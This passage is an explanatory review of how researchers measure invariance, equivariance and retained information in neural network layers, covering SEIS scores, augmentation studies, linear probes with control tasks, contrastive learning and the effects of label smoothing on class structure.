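In the paper's tests, Goodfellow's ratio often indicated less invariance in networks trained with augmentation, the opposite of what the normalised variance indicated. This may not be a fair test of Goodfellow's measure. The paper's formula averages over the whole dataset, and its text describes the threshold as the value that only 1% of activations fall below. Taken literally, this means a unit would fire on 99% of inputs and the ratio could never exceed 1.01. The wording may be a slip, but this evidence isn't enough to rule out Goodfellow's measure without a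 check of the code.

### Separating invariance from equivariance

The scores above don't distinguish a layer that loses information when an image shifts from one whose feature maps shift with it. Lin and colleagues designed the two SEIS scores to tell these cases apart.

They rearrange a layer's activations so that each row is a position in the map and each column is one channel's map for one image. For example, a layer with 128 maps of 8 by 8, recorded on 500 images, gives 64 rows and 64,000 columns. A second matrix holds the activations for the altered images. They reduce each matrix to the directions that explain 99% of its variance, then apply canonical correlation analysis. This finds a weighted sum of positions in the original maps and another in the altered maps that correlate as strongly as possible, then further pairs in the same way, each uncorrelated with those before it. If pair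 $i$ has correlation $\rho_i$ and weights $w_i$ and $v_i$, the scores for $r$ pairs are

$$S_{\text{equiv}}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i,\qquad S_{\text{inv}}=\frac1r\sum_{i=1}^{r}\rho_i\,\frac{|\langle w_i,v_i\rangle|}{\|w_i\|\,\|v_i\|}.$$

Suppose a shift moves a pattern from the left of the map to the right. The weights $w_i$ then cover positions on the left and $v_i$ positions on the right. Their correlation is high, which raises the equivariance score, but the weights don't overlap, so the invariance score stays low. Multiplying all activations by a constant affects neither score.

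Lin and colleagues checked the invariance and equivariance scores by transforming a digit classifier's activations directly, so they knew what to expect. With no transformation, both were close to 1. When they shifted, scaled or rotated the activation maps, equivariance stayed above 0.85 and invariance dropped sharply. For random activations, both scores were near zero.

The method matches each channel with itself, so it would miss equivariance that moves responses between channels, as when a rotation swaps the responses of horizontal and vertical stroke detectors. It also needs maps with several positions, so it can't be used on the fully connected layers at the end of many networks. The printed formula reduces the two matrices separately before taking the cosine between $w_i$ and $v_i$, so the two sets of weights refer to different directions and may differ in number. Converting both back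 into weights on positions before taking the cosine would make them comparable.

### Does augmentation make layers more invariant?

Hernández-García and colleagues trained All-CNN, a network with nine convolutional layers, on CIFAR-10 with random changes to the images' geometry, brightness and contrast. They then measured invariance on all 10,000 test images under five random alterations of the same kinds. The layers were no more invariant than the raw pixels.

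Dao and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 with and without augmentation and averaged the results over ten trials. Augmentation made all but the first one or two layers more invariant, meaning that their activations changed less when the images were altered. The difference between the two networks grew fastest in the first of the three blocks and again in the final layer, which averages each feature map over its positions.

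Lin and colleagues also found that invariance increased when they trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with small rotations, shifts and changes of size. In the deepest layer, the invariance score was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without, and the equivariance score was 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without. They report similar trends for ResNet-50 and ResNet-101.

| Study | Augmented network compared with | Unaffected by overall scale | Result |
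|---|---|---|---|
| Hernández-García and colleagues | Raw pixels | Yes | No more invariant |
| Dao and colleagues | Unaugmented network | No | More invariant after the first layers |
| Lin and colleagues | Unaugmented network | Yes | More invariant and more equivariant |

Much of the conflict disappears when comparisons with the pixels are separated from comparisons with an unaugmented network. Suppose the pixels score 0.5, a layer of the unaugmented network 0.3 and the same layer of the augmented network 0.5. The augmented layer is no more invariant than the pixels, but it is more invariant than it would have been without augmentation. Hernández-García and colleagues did not measure an unaugmented network, so their result can't show that augmentation had no effect.

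Equivariance may also help explain why the layers scored no better than pixels. Convolutional maps tend to shift with the image, and a score that compares activations unit by unit counts this shift as a change, just as it does for pixels. A layer that kept all the information and shifted it with the image would probably score about as well as the pixels.

If augmentation made the activations smaller, the ratio used by Dao and colleagues would fall without any gain in invariance. Batch normalisation limits this in a ResNet but doesn't prevent it, because each channel also has a learned scale factor. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* uses a normalised score and includes networks trained without augmentation. It trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly wide ranges of rotation, scaling or shifting, then measured every network's invariance on the widest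 range. Wider ranges in training gave more invariance, mostly in the fully connected layers and occasionally in the last convolutional ones. So the increase does not depend on scale, but it may be concentrated later in the network than the ratio of Dao and colleagues suggests.

The size of the increase is less certain. Lin and colleagues do not report how much the scores in their comparison vary between seeds. Elsewhere in the paper, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 has an invariance score of about 0.34 in its deepest layer, but it is unclear whether its training included the geometric augmentation. If it was trained with either of the two procedures in the comparison, its score differs from that of the network trained the same way by 0.06 or 0.07, about half the reported effect of 0.13. The permutation tests described earlier would show whether the effect exceeds chance, and they apply directly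 because each network has its own score.

*Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* reports that the average normalised variance of each layer barely varied across 30 networks with different initial weights, which suggests that the seed has little effect on this average. The paper also reports a statistical test but interprets high p-values as evidence of a difference, the reverse of the usual reading, so the small spread is the better evidence. Untrained networks agreed about as closely, so augmentation does not produce the agreement between seeds, and networks with similar averages have not necessarily learned the same representation.

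Kvinge and colleagues also made a direct comparison. For each of three architectures, they trained five networks with rotation augmentation and five without, on overhead images of ships. They report that the networks trained without augmentation had consistently lower scores, which on their scale means more invariance, but they present this as confirmation that the measure works. They probably swapped the two conditions in that sentence, so the comparison is weak evidence until someone checks the underlying data.

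### How both scores can rise together

Lin and colleagues take the higher scores as evidence against a strict trade-off between invariance and equivariance. However, the invariance score is the equivariance score with each correlation multiplied by a cosine between 0 and 1, so it rises when the correlations rise and the cosines stay the same.

Dividing the invariance score by the equivariance score gives the average cosine, weighted by correlation. The average was 0.28/0.45 = 0.62 without augmentation and 0.41/0.62 = 0.66 with it. If the average cosine had stayed at 0.62, the higher correlations alone would have raised the invariance score to about 0.39. By this calculation, roughly four-fifths of the apparent gain in invariance comes from the higher correlations, and the rest comes from maps that stay in place better when the image changes.

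The correlations also depend on how the researcher alters the images. If every image is rotated by the same angle, a single linear map can undo the rotation, and a perfectly equivariant layer can score 1. No single map can undo the rotations if each image gets its own random angle, and both correlations would then be higher for a layer that reacts less to rotation. The paper's description fits either procedure. Researchers can avoid the problem by applying the same alteration to all images and repeating the measurement for several alterations.

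Segmentation networks provide a contrast because their task requires equivariance. They assign a class to every pixel, so their output should move when the image moves. An encoder condenses the image much as a classifier does, and a decoder expands the result into a full-sized label map. Lin and colleagues trained one such network on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with labelled pixels. In the encoder, augmentation raised both scores, as in the classifiers, and invariance at the narrowest point rose from about 0.09 to 0.18. In the decoder, augmentation mainly raised equivariance, from about 0.44 to 0.63 in one early layer, while invariance stayed low throughout.

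The effect of an augmentation can therefore depend on what information the next layers use, so a low invariance score in a decoder is not evidence that augmentation failed. An encoder trained for both classification and segmentation scored higher on both measures at the narrowest point than one trained for either task alone, so the scores depend on the task as well as the augmentation.

Other studies found less evidence that augmentation makes layers equivariant. Kvinge and colleagues trained ten networks on rotated digits and tested whether each channel's map rotated with the image. Apart from a small jump at the start, this equivariance did not improve in any layer during training, although the representation just before the output became more invariant. They conclude that the final layers produce most of the learned invariance. Their test is stricter than SEIS, which accepts any linear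 map between positions. Like SEIS, it ignores channels that trade places. A preliminary search for filters that were rotated copies of one another found no sign that augmentation had created them. The rotated features that Bruintjes and colleagues found in a digit classifier did not seem to depend on augmentation either.

### Invariance mostly for familiar images

A score measured on test images that resemble the training images is weak evidence about other images. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) tested six ImageNet classifiers trained with random crops, which show a network images in many slightly different positions. When the researchers shrank each image and placed it on a black background, shifting it by one pixel changed the predicted class for up to 30% of images, even though training with random crops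 should have made the classifiers insensitive to such a shift.

Predictions changed much less often for images that looked like the training data. With the image close to full size, a one-pixel shift or change of size altered the prediction about 10% of the time. The researchers also measured how typical each test image was by its similarity to its ten nearest training images in the layer before the output. Predictions almost never changed for the most typical images, but they changed close to 30% of the time for the least typical, even when the researchers cropped the images exactly as in training. Most ImageNet photographs show a large, centred object, so a network can fit its training data without becoming invariant for small or off-centre ones.

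Azulay and Weiss trained three ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10: one without augmentation, one on shrunken images placed at random positions on a black background, and one on enlarged, randomly cropped images. Each augmentation made predictions more stable mostly for test images prepared in the same way. To detect this limit in a layer, a researcher would need to measure its invariance with sizes and backgrounds that weren't used in training, as well as with the training alterations.

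They also trained classifiers on intermediate layers and found that a one-pixel shift changed the predictions less than 5% of the time for early layers and increasingly often for deeper ones. A classifier can give stable answers without invariant activations, for instance by summing a feature over all positions, so this result does not necessarily contradict the finding by Lin and colleagues that invariance grows with depth. Stable answers are harder to get from deeper layers because many networks skip positions as they shrink their feature maps, so a small shift can move a sharp response into a gap. A small network that skipped no positions was completely invariant to shifts, even for image sizes it was not trained on.

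Kvinge and colleagues tested networks trained on randomly rotated digits, measuring their invariance to rotation on images less like the training data: noisy, blurred and inverted digits, letters from other alphabets, and grey CIFAR-10 photographs. Just before the output, the trained networks were considerably more invariant than untrained ones, so some of what they learned carried over. At the output, the untrained networks were the most invariant, probably because they barely respond to any input. An untrained network is therefore a useful control for checking whether high invariance at the output could simply reflect a weak response to all inputs.

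### How much comes from the data itself

Photographs already show objects in different positions, sizes and lighting, so a network can learn invariance without augmentation. In *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021) separated the effect of the photographs from that of augmentation by measuring invariance in a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer when untrained, when trained on ImageNet without augmentation, and when trained with random crops and flips. Their score has the same form as that of Hernández-García and colleagues but uses the cosine distance between activations in the layer just before the output. They normalised it by the distance between two randomly chosen images, one of them altered.

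Training on the photographs accounted for most of the invariance to shifts and changes in appearance. Augmentation increased invariance to shifts slightly and to changes in size barely at all, even though random crops vary both position and size. Training reduced invariance to rotation and shearing, which makes sense for ImageNet because orientation often helps identify an object.

In *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, by contrast, augmentation had a clear effect. The datasets may explain the difference. Handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs seldom appear upside down, so only augmentation can teach a network to handle every angle, but ImageNet already contains objects in many positions. If so, the effect of an augmentation depends on how much variation it adds to the data.

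Accuracy does not measure how much invariance an augmentation added. Random cropping raised the ResNet-18's accuracy from 63.5% to 70.1% but had only a small effect on the measured invariance. Some of the gain may come from invariance that a score on one layer doesn't capture, or from the other effect Dao and colleagues identified, which is to penalise weights that fit individual examples too closely.

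The choice of layer can reverse a comparison between architectures. Bouchacourt and colleagues found that trained vision transformers were slightly more invariant to shifts than ResNets. Lin and colleagues found very low invariance in a vision transformer, with scores between 0.03 and 0.06, compared with 0.14 at the output of a ResNet-101. They scored the transformer's image patches and excluded the class token, which collects information about the whole image. They also combined shifts with rotations and changes of size. Patches need to preserve where things are, so they can have low invariance even when the class token is nearly invariant.

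### Training a layer to be invariant

Ordinary augmentation rewards a network for giving every altered copy the right label, but doesn't require the copies to have similar activations. Hernández-García and colleagues added this requirement to the loss. Each batch of training examples $B$ contains several altered copies of each of K source images. If $S_k$ is the set of copies of image $k$, the additional loss for a layer is

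$$L_{\text{inv}}=\frac{\frac1K\sum_k\frac{1}{|S_k|^2}\sum_{x_i,x_j\in S_k}d(x_i,x_j)}{\frac{1}{|B|^2}\sum_{x_i,x_j\in B}d(x_i,x_j)}.$$

This is the average distance between copies of the same image, divided by the average distance between all images in the batch. (The printed formula lacks the factor 1/K, but the paper describes an average that doesn't depend on batch size.) Because of the division, the network can't lower the loss just by shrinking its activations. The classification loss has a weight of 0.9. The layers share the remaining 0.1, and the last layer's share is ten times the first's.

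With this loss, the layers of All-CNN became increasingly invariant with depth, except for the last one, which produces the class scores. Training took about 10% longer. Test accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 91.5% for ordinary augmentation, but only one network was trained per condition, so the difference could be due to chance. The invariance result is also not fully independent of the training, because the score used to evaluate the network is almost the same quantity that training minimised. Without the additional loss, the distance between copies of an image, relative to the distance between different images, kept growing during training, which suggests that training on classification alone did not make this network more invariant.

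Contrastive learning also rewards similar activations for altered copies, without labels. In tests of mirrored images, Kvinge and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR, a contrastive method, was much more invariant than two networks trained with labels. A network trained by another label-free method, without a contrastive loss, had no such advantage. The invariance therefore seems to come from the contrastive loss rather than the absence of labels. A similar penalty can keep a language model's activations consistent across rewordings of a prompt.

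*Beyond Supervised vs. Unsupervised* (Gwilliam and Shrivastava, 2022) compares six unsupervised methods with supervised training by computing CKA between each network's activations for clean and altered images. The unsupervised networks were more invariant to the colour changes and blurring used in their training, and somewhat more invariant to rotations and vertical flips, which their training did not include.

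However, CKA is a questionable invariance score because it ignores rotations of activation space. In the earlier example, a layer swaps its horizontal and vertical stroke detectors when the image rotates by 90 degrees. The two activation matrices would have a CKA of exactly 1, even though the layer is equivariant, not invariant. A distance that compares each unit's activations on the original and rotated images would detect the swap.

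Invariance can also remove information that a later task needs. Gwilliam and Shrivastava point out that a network trained to ignore colour is likely to do poorly at identifying birds, where colour is often the main clue. An invariance score can show that a layer reacts less to a change of colour, but a probe is needed to test whether the colour can still be recovered from the layer's activations.

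## Testing what a layer still encodes with probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input, such as an image's hue, from a layer's activations. If it succeeds on new images, the layer encodes the property in a form that a weighted sum of activations can extract.

In network A from the earlier examples, slanting the writing changes one of the two units. If that unit's activations were a hundred times smaller, the layer's invariance score would exceed 0.999, yet a probe could still detect slant perfectly by giving the unit a large weight. In network C, which has no slant information, a probe could only guess.

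### Training a probe

1. Freeze the network, so that training the probe can't change the network's weights.
2. Choose a property, alter each image by a random amount and keep that amount as the label.
3. Record the activations $h$ at each layer and train a separate probe on each. For a property with several categories, the probe computes a score for each category as $Ah+b$, where training sets the weights $A$ and the constants $b$.
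4. Measure accuracy on images that the probe was not trained on, with all the altered copies of an image on the same side of the split.
5. Compare the accuracy with several baselines.

Random amounts keep the property independent of what the image shows. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) could not randomise the camera settings they probed for, because these are fixed once someone takes a photo. If bird photos tend to have a particular focal length, a probe can predict the focal length from the bird. They therefore masked the central 95% of each photo, which hid the objects, and ensured that no photographer's pictures appeared in both the training and test sets.

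Each baseline answers a different question:

| Baseline | What it means if the probe does better |
|---|---|
| Guessing | The layer encodes the property |
| Probe on the raw pixels | The network makes the property easier to extract |
| Same layer of an untrained network | Training contributed, not just the architecture |
| Same layer of a network trained without the augmentation | The augmentation added the information, preserved it or made it easier to extract |

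Only the last baseline measures the effect of augmentation. It needs several seeds per condition and a permutation test.

### Ranking zoom, hue and contrast

In *Do CNNs Encode Data Augmentations?*, Yan and Huang (2020) probed a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. They selected about 86,000 ImageNet photos with a single marked object and enough space around it to zoom in or out. They trained the probes on 65,000 of these photos and validated them on the other 21,000.

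It is hard to define zoom so that a given value means the same for a teapot and an elephant, so the probe only had to rank two versions of the same photo. Each version $x$ had a random amount $v$ of the alteration, and the probe gave it a score $f(x)$. For versions $i$ and $j$, training minimised

$$\log\Big(1+\exp\big(-\mathrm{sgn}(v_i-v_j)\,(f(x_i)-f(x_j))\big)\Big),$$

which is small when the version with more of the alteration has a much higher score. Guessing gives 50% accuracy. The probe used activations from all layers at once, with each channel averaged over positions.

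Yan and Huang trained the same kind of probe on the raw pixels. For zoom and aspect ratio, they also trained one on the strength of coarse and fine detail in patches of 8 by 8 pixels. This frequency baseline tests whether the probe could predict zoom from the amount of fine detail alone. The table gives validation accuracy in per cent.

| Property | Pixels | Frequencies | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
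| Zoom in | 46.4 | 46.6 | 90.1 | 84.9 |
| Zoom out | 51.8 | 52.4 | 68.8 | 64.8 |
| Aspect ratio | 54.9 | 57.7 | 80.9 | 81.3 |
| Hue | 65.0 | – | 71.6 | 66.0 |
| Saturation | 98.9 | – | 98.3 | 94.0 |
| Contrast | 62.0 | – | 100.0 | 99.7 |
| Brightness | 100.0 | – | 100.0 | 98.8 |

Zoom and aspect ratio are much easier to extract from both networks than from the baselines. But the pixel baseline is weak here because it has 150,528 inputs and overfits. For zooming in, it reached 97.7% on the training photos. Saturation and brightness are about as easy to extract from the pixels as from the ResNets, so finding them in the ResNets shows only that the networks preserved this information.

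The large gap for contrast may not depend much on learning. Raising the contrast makes bright pixels brighter and dark pixels darker, and these changes largely cancel in a weighted sum of pixels. They would not cancel in a convolutional layer that sets negative values to zero, so even a probe on an untrained network might do well.

The probe on ResNet-50 scored lower than the one on ResNet-18 for every property except aspect ratio. Yan and Huang suggest either that the ResNet-50 probe overfitted because it had more inputs, or that the larger network removes the alterations more thoroughly. The ResNet-50 probe also did worse on the training photos for all seven properties, which is evidence against overfitting.

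### The signal fades in later layers

To find where the networks encode each property, Yan and Huang multiplied the probe's weight on each channel by the standard deviation of the channel's activation. A weight of 2 on a channel that varies by 0.1 then counts as much as a weight of 0.2 on one that varies by 1. They took the average or the maximum over each layer's channels and scaled the results to sum to 1. Early layers were generally the most important. Contrast, zoom and aspect ratio depended on somewhat deeper layers than brightness and saturation did.

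This measure can mislead when two layers carry the same information, because the probe may rely on one and ignore the other. Yan and Huang therefore also trained probes on single blocks of ResNet-18, with these validation accuracies in per cent:

| Property | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Block 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom in | 92.2 | 92.8 | 89.1 | 90.0 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
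| Aspect ratio | 78.7 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 87.2 | 79.1 | 62.8 |
| Hue | 77.5 | 76.6 | 73.0 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 65.8 |

They conclude that the network encodes the alterations early and then normalises them away. The evidence is stronger for zoom and aspect ratio than for hue. For hue, probe accuracy on the training photos rose from 75.1% in the first block to 82.1% in the last, so part of the fall in validation accuracy probably comes from overfitting in later blocks, which have more channels. For zoom and aspect ratio, training accuracy also fell from the first block to the last.

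A probe on the first block alone reached 77.5% accuracy for hue, compared with 71.6% for a probe on all layers together, whose input included that block. A probe's accuracy is therefore only a lower limit on how much a layer encodes.

Yan and Huang did not test an untrained network or compare networks trained with and without each augmentation, so their results show that the layers encode zoom and hue, but not how augmentation affects this. The signal might fade just as much without augmentation, because a network that recognises dogs at any size hardly needs the zoom level in its last layers. All the photos also came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had probably been trained on them.

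### Comparing networks trained with different augmentations

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for the faint traces that cameras and image processing leave in pixels. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different sets of augmentations, then used linear probes to predict properties such as JPEG compression, resizing and camera model. Their standard training already applied random alterations from a predefined list.

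Removing augmentations usually made the traces easier to decode. Adding blur made processing traces harder to decode but had little effect on camera traces. Combining blur with colour changes and conversion to grey greatly reduced the network's sensitivity to both kinds of trace. None of these augmentations changes the JPEG settings directly, so an augmentation can affect how well a network encodes properties other than the one it varies. Blur probably does this by removing the fine pixel patterns that carry the traces.

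The researchers also probed all five blocks of each network. In every network, the traces were easy to decode after two blocks and easier after three. In the network with standard training, they then faded, and the extra augmentations lowered the probes' accuracy further. In another network, trained on photos whose JPEG settings were correlated with their class, the probes' accuracy kept rising in the deeper blocks. The fading that Yan and Huang observed therefore seems to depend on whether the information helps with the task.

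Ramos and colleagues had earlier compared 47 ready-made networks. Processing traces were easiest to decode from networks trained to match images with captions, and generally hardest from self-supervised networks, which learn without labels and use heavy augmentation. These groups also differ in training data and objective, so they trained a caption-based network with and without augmentation, and found that augmentation reduced the traces in that network too.

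### What SimCLR's projection head discards

A contrastive loss directly rewards a network for discarding the properties that augmentation changes. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) introduced SimCLR, which adds a small network, the projection head, after the last layer of a ResNet. The loss applies only to the head's output, and engineers discard the head after training.

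Chen and colleagues added rotation, noise and an edge filter to the alterations used in training, then trained probes to identify the alteration from the activations before and after the head. Both layers had 2,048 units, so a difference in width can't explain the results, which are shown here as accuracy in per cent.

| What the probe predicts | Guessing | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
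| Colour or grey | 80 | 99.3 | 97.4 |
| Rotation (four angles) | 25 | 67.6 | 25.6 |
| Original or noisy | 50 | 99.5 | 59.6 |
| Original or edge-filtered | 50 | 96.6 | 56.3 |

From the head's output, the probe could predict rotation only slightly better than chance, even though it had a hidden layer and could detect more complex patterns than a linear probe. It could still distinguish colour from grey images almost as well as before the head, although training also included random conversion to grey. Training for invariance therefore doesn't remove every property changed by augmentation. To confirm that rotation information was lost because training included rotation, one would also have to probe a head trained without rotation.

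*Substance or Style* (2023) likewise found that SimCLR's head made alterations harder to identify. Replacing the linear probe on the head's output with a network that had a hidden layer of about 16,000 units raised accuracy on its fine-grained test by 10.66%, so the output still contained some information that the linear probe couldn't extract. A linear probe's failure therefore doesn't prove that a layer has lost a property.

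The choice of property to probe for also matters. *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?* (Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues, 2021) compares a ResNet-50 trained with SimCLR to one trained with labels. Probes for the image's class improved steadily with depth in both networks, so probing for class alone would have missed that only SimCLR's last layers became much more invariant to augmentation, as measured by CKA.

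### Shape and texture under different augmentations

Networks trained on ImageNet often classify images by texture where people would use shape. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) measured this in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* using images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a knife with the texture of an elephant. Of the images that a network classified by either shape or texture, they calculated the fraction it classified by shape.

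A ResNet-50 trained with ordinary random crops chose the shape 19.5% of the time. Adding colour distortion, blur and noise raised this to 36.1%, and using larger crops raised it to 48.7%. Applying the alterations more often and training for longer raised it to 62.2%, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

Hermann and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify an image's shape or texture, with 16 options for each. A ResNet-50 gave the correct shape for only 15.7% of the images, but a probe on its last convolutional layer identified the shape 66.2% of the time and the texture 80.9% of the time. In AlexNet, shape was easier to decode than texture from the last convolutional layer (77.9% compared with 65.6%). Shape became harder to decode in the layers that followed.

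Both probed networks were trained on central crops without the colour, blur or noise augmentations, so the experiment can't show whether those augmentations make a network encode more shape information or only rely on it more.

In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) compared ResNet-50s trained in three ways. Some were trained on ordinary ImageNet, some on a stylised version with altered textures, and some on both versions and then further on the ordinary one. To estimate how many units encode shape, they measured how strongly each unit's activations correlate across pairs of images with the same shape but different textures. To estimate how many encode texture, they used pairs with the same texture but different objects.

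In the last of five stages, the estimated share of shape units was 17.0% after ordinary training and 26.2% after stylised training. In each of the first three stages, the two shares differed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The shares are relative estimates from a formula that divides the units between shape, texture and everything else, not counts of units that respond only to shape.

Islam and colleagues then froze each network and trained a small convolutional network on its last layer to predict which pixels belong to an object. They trained a second one to also predict the object's class at each pixel. The scores are the percentage overlap between the predicted and true regions.

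| Frozen ResNet-50 | Outline, ordinary photos | Class, ordinary photos | Outline, stylised photos | Class, stylised photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 58.0 | 6.0 | – | – |
| Ordinary ImageNet | 79.8 | 61.6 | 45.7 | 8.5 |
| Stylised ImageNet | 76.4 | 53.7 | 60.3 | 26.4 |
| Both, then ordinary | 77.8 | 58.0 | 44.5 | 9.0 |

The untrained network scored 58.0%, so much of the outline can be recovered without training the ResNet, which is why this baseline matters. Stylised training made shape easier to decode from stylised photos but slightly harder from ordinary ones, so an augmentation's apparent effect depends on the images used to test the probe. Mixing both versions is closest to ordinary augmentation, but the advantage on stylised photos disappeared after the extra training on ordinary photos.

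### Does the probe learn the task itself?

High probe accuracy may reflect what the probe learned more than what the layer encodes. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested this on ELMo, an early language model, in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes assigned one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb, to each word in a sentence. In the control task, each distinct word had a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

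| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The large hidden layer raised accuracy by 0.1 percentage points on the real task and 21.6 on the control task, which is a good reason to start with a linear probe. Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% compared with 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 compared with 26.0).

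*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation really encodes the property. Two papers give reasons to doubt this. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike real language because it gives each word one fixed tag, whereas a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) points out that control accuracy also depends on the representation, because a layer that makes words easy to recognise also makes their random tags easy to learn. If augmentation changes how easily a probe can tell individual inputs apart, it can change selectivity without changing how well the layer encodes the property.

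When alterations such as zoom are applied in random amounts and the probe is tested on new images, it cannot succeed by memorisation. It could still predict the property from raw visual detail, so baseline probes trained on pixels and on an untrained network's activations are needed for comparison.

When the property can't be randomised, a control can test for the likely source of error. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which activations from a language model's written reasoning would help it answer correctly without reasoning. Activations from earlier positions helped more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels among activations from the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis did better with the real labels. Researchers probing for camera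 settings could similarly shuffle the settings among photos of the same class.

### Information the network does not use

Even a well-controlled probe can show only that information is available, not that the network uses it. The ResNet-50 that Hermann and colleagues probed encoded shape but rarely classified by it. The size of the gap between how well the probe decoded shape and how often the network classified by it is hard to interpret, because only the probe was trained on images with conflicting shape and texture.

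One way to test whether a network uses a property is to check whether the property affects its behaviour. Ramos and colleagues photographed the same objects with smartphones and older digital cameras, then used each network's activations to search for the matching photo from the other type of camera. The match was harder to find when the other photos in the search came from the same type of camera as the query. This alone reduced one network's success rate from nearly perfect to below 85%. The camera traces therefore affected which photos the network represented as similar.

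Stojnić and colleagues used probes to test networks trained on three sets of 6.4 million captioned photos, in which the link between subject and camera settings was weak, natural or strong. The stronger link consistently made the networks' results more sensitive to traces of the camera settings, but probe accuracy showed no clear pattern. A probe can therefore miss a change in how much a network relies on a property. Changing a layer's activations can test more directly whether the information in that layer affects the output.

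## Measuring what regularisers do to class structure and sparsity

A linear probe can classify images with 100% accuracy from either of two layers that arrange the classes very differently. One may pack each class into a tight cluster, while the other spreads each class out until it almost touches its neighbours. Label smoothing, dropout and weight decay all change this arrangement. Researchers describe it using class separation, the share of non-zero activations, effective rank and several scores for an extreme arrangement called neural collapse.

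### Three scores worked out on four images

Class separation measures how tightly a layer groups images of the same class relative to the overall spread. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, base it on cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two images' activations. If $\bar d_{\text{within}}$ is the average distance between images of the same class and $\bar d_{\text{total}}$ the average over all images, the score is

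$$R^2=1-\frac{\bar d_{\text{within}}}{\bar d_{\text{total}}}.$$

It is 1 when all images of a class point in the same direction, and 0 when a class is as spread out as the whole dataset. Both averages include each image's zero distance to itself.

The share of non-zero activations is the fraction of entries in the activation matrix above zero. A layer with a low share is sparse. Effective rank estimates how many directions the activations use. If $\sigma_k$ are the singular values of the centred matrix, which measure the spread along each direction, then

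$$p_k=\frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j},\qquad \text{effective rank}=\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big).$$

A layer that spreads its activations equally over five directions has an effective rank of 5. A related score, stable rank, is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value.

Suppose four networks with two units each process two 3s and two 8s.

| Network | The two 3s | The two 8s | Class separation | Non-zero | Effective rank |
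|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | (5, 0), (4, 3) | (0, 5), (3, 4) | 0.64 | 75% | 1.69 |
| F | (5, 0), (4.8, 1.4) | (0, 5), (1.4, 4.8) | 0.95 | 75% | 1.45 |
| G | (5, 0), (5, 0) | (0, 5), (0, 5) | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| H | (4, 3), (4, 3) | (3, 4), (3, 4) | 1 | 100% | 1 |

In network E, the cosine between the two 3s is 20/25 = 0.8, so their distance is 0.2, and the same holds for the 8s. The average distance within a class is 0.1, counting each image's zero distance to itself. The average over all pairs of images is 0.28, so the separation is 1 − 0.1/0.28 = 0.64.

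A linear probe would classify all four images correctly in each of these networks. Networks G and H both have perfect separation, but G uses half its activations and H uses all of them, so a rise in separation doesn't imply a rise in sparsity. The classes are only 16 degrees apart in H, compared with 90 degrees in G, but class separation doesn't reflect this difference because it is a ratio.

### Label smoothing tightens clusters and erases similarities

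Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, studied the penultimate layer, whose activations the last layer turns into class scores. The last layer has a weight vector for each class, which they call a template, and an image scores higher for a class when its activations are closer to that class's template. Under ordinary training, the scores for the wrong classes can differ freely. Label smoothing gives all the wrong classes the same target, so the loss is lowest when the correct score exceeds each wrong one by the same fixed amount. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one, so the ideal gap is ln(0.91/0.01), or about 4.5. An image's activations should therefore lie close to the correct class's template and equally far from all the others.

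To check this, Müller and colleagues picked three classes at a time and projected the activations onto the plane through the three templates. The classes formed broad clusters without smoothing, but much tighter ones at the corners of a regular triangle when smoothing was used. The pattern appeared in AlexNet on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100 and Inception-v4 on ImageNet. Smoothing changed their accuracy by at most 0.6 percentage points.

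In the ImageNet network they also plotted two similar classes, toy poodles and miniature poodles, with a third, the tench (a fish). Without smoothing, the activations varied continuously between the poodles and the tench, so one could measure how much a given poodle resembled a tench. Smoothing removed almost all of this information.

This loss of information matters in distillation, where a small network learns from a larger one's outputs instead of from the labels. On MNIST, a large network trained with dropout had an error of 0.67%, and the small network that learned from it reached 0.74%. Replacing dropout with label smoothing lowered the large network's error to 0.59% but raised the small one's to 0.91%, because the large network's outputs contained less for the small one to learn.

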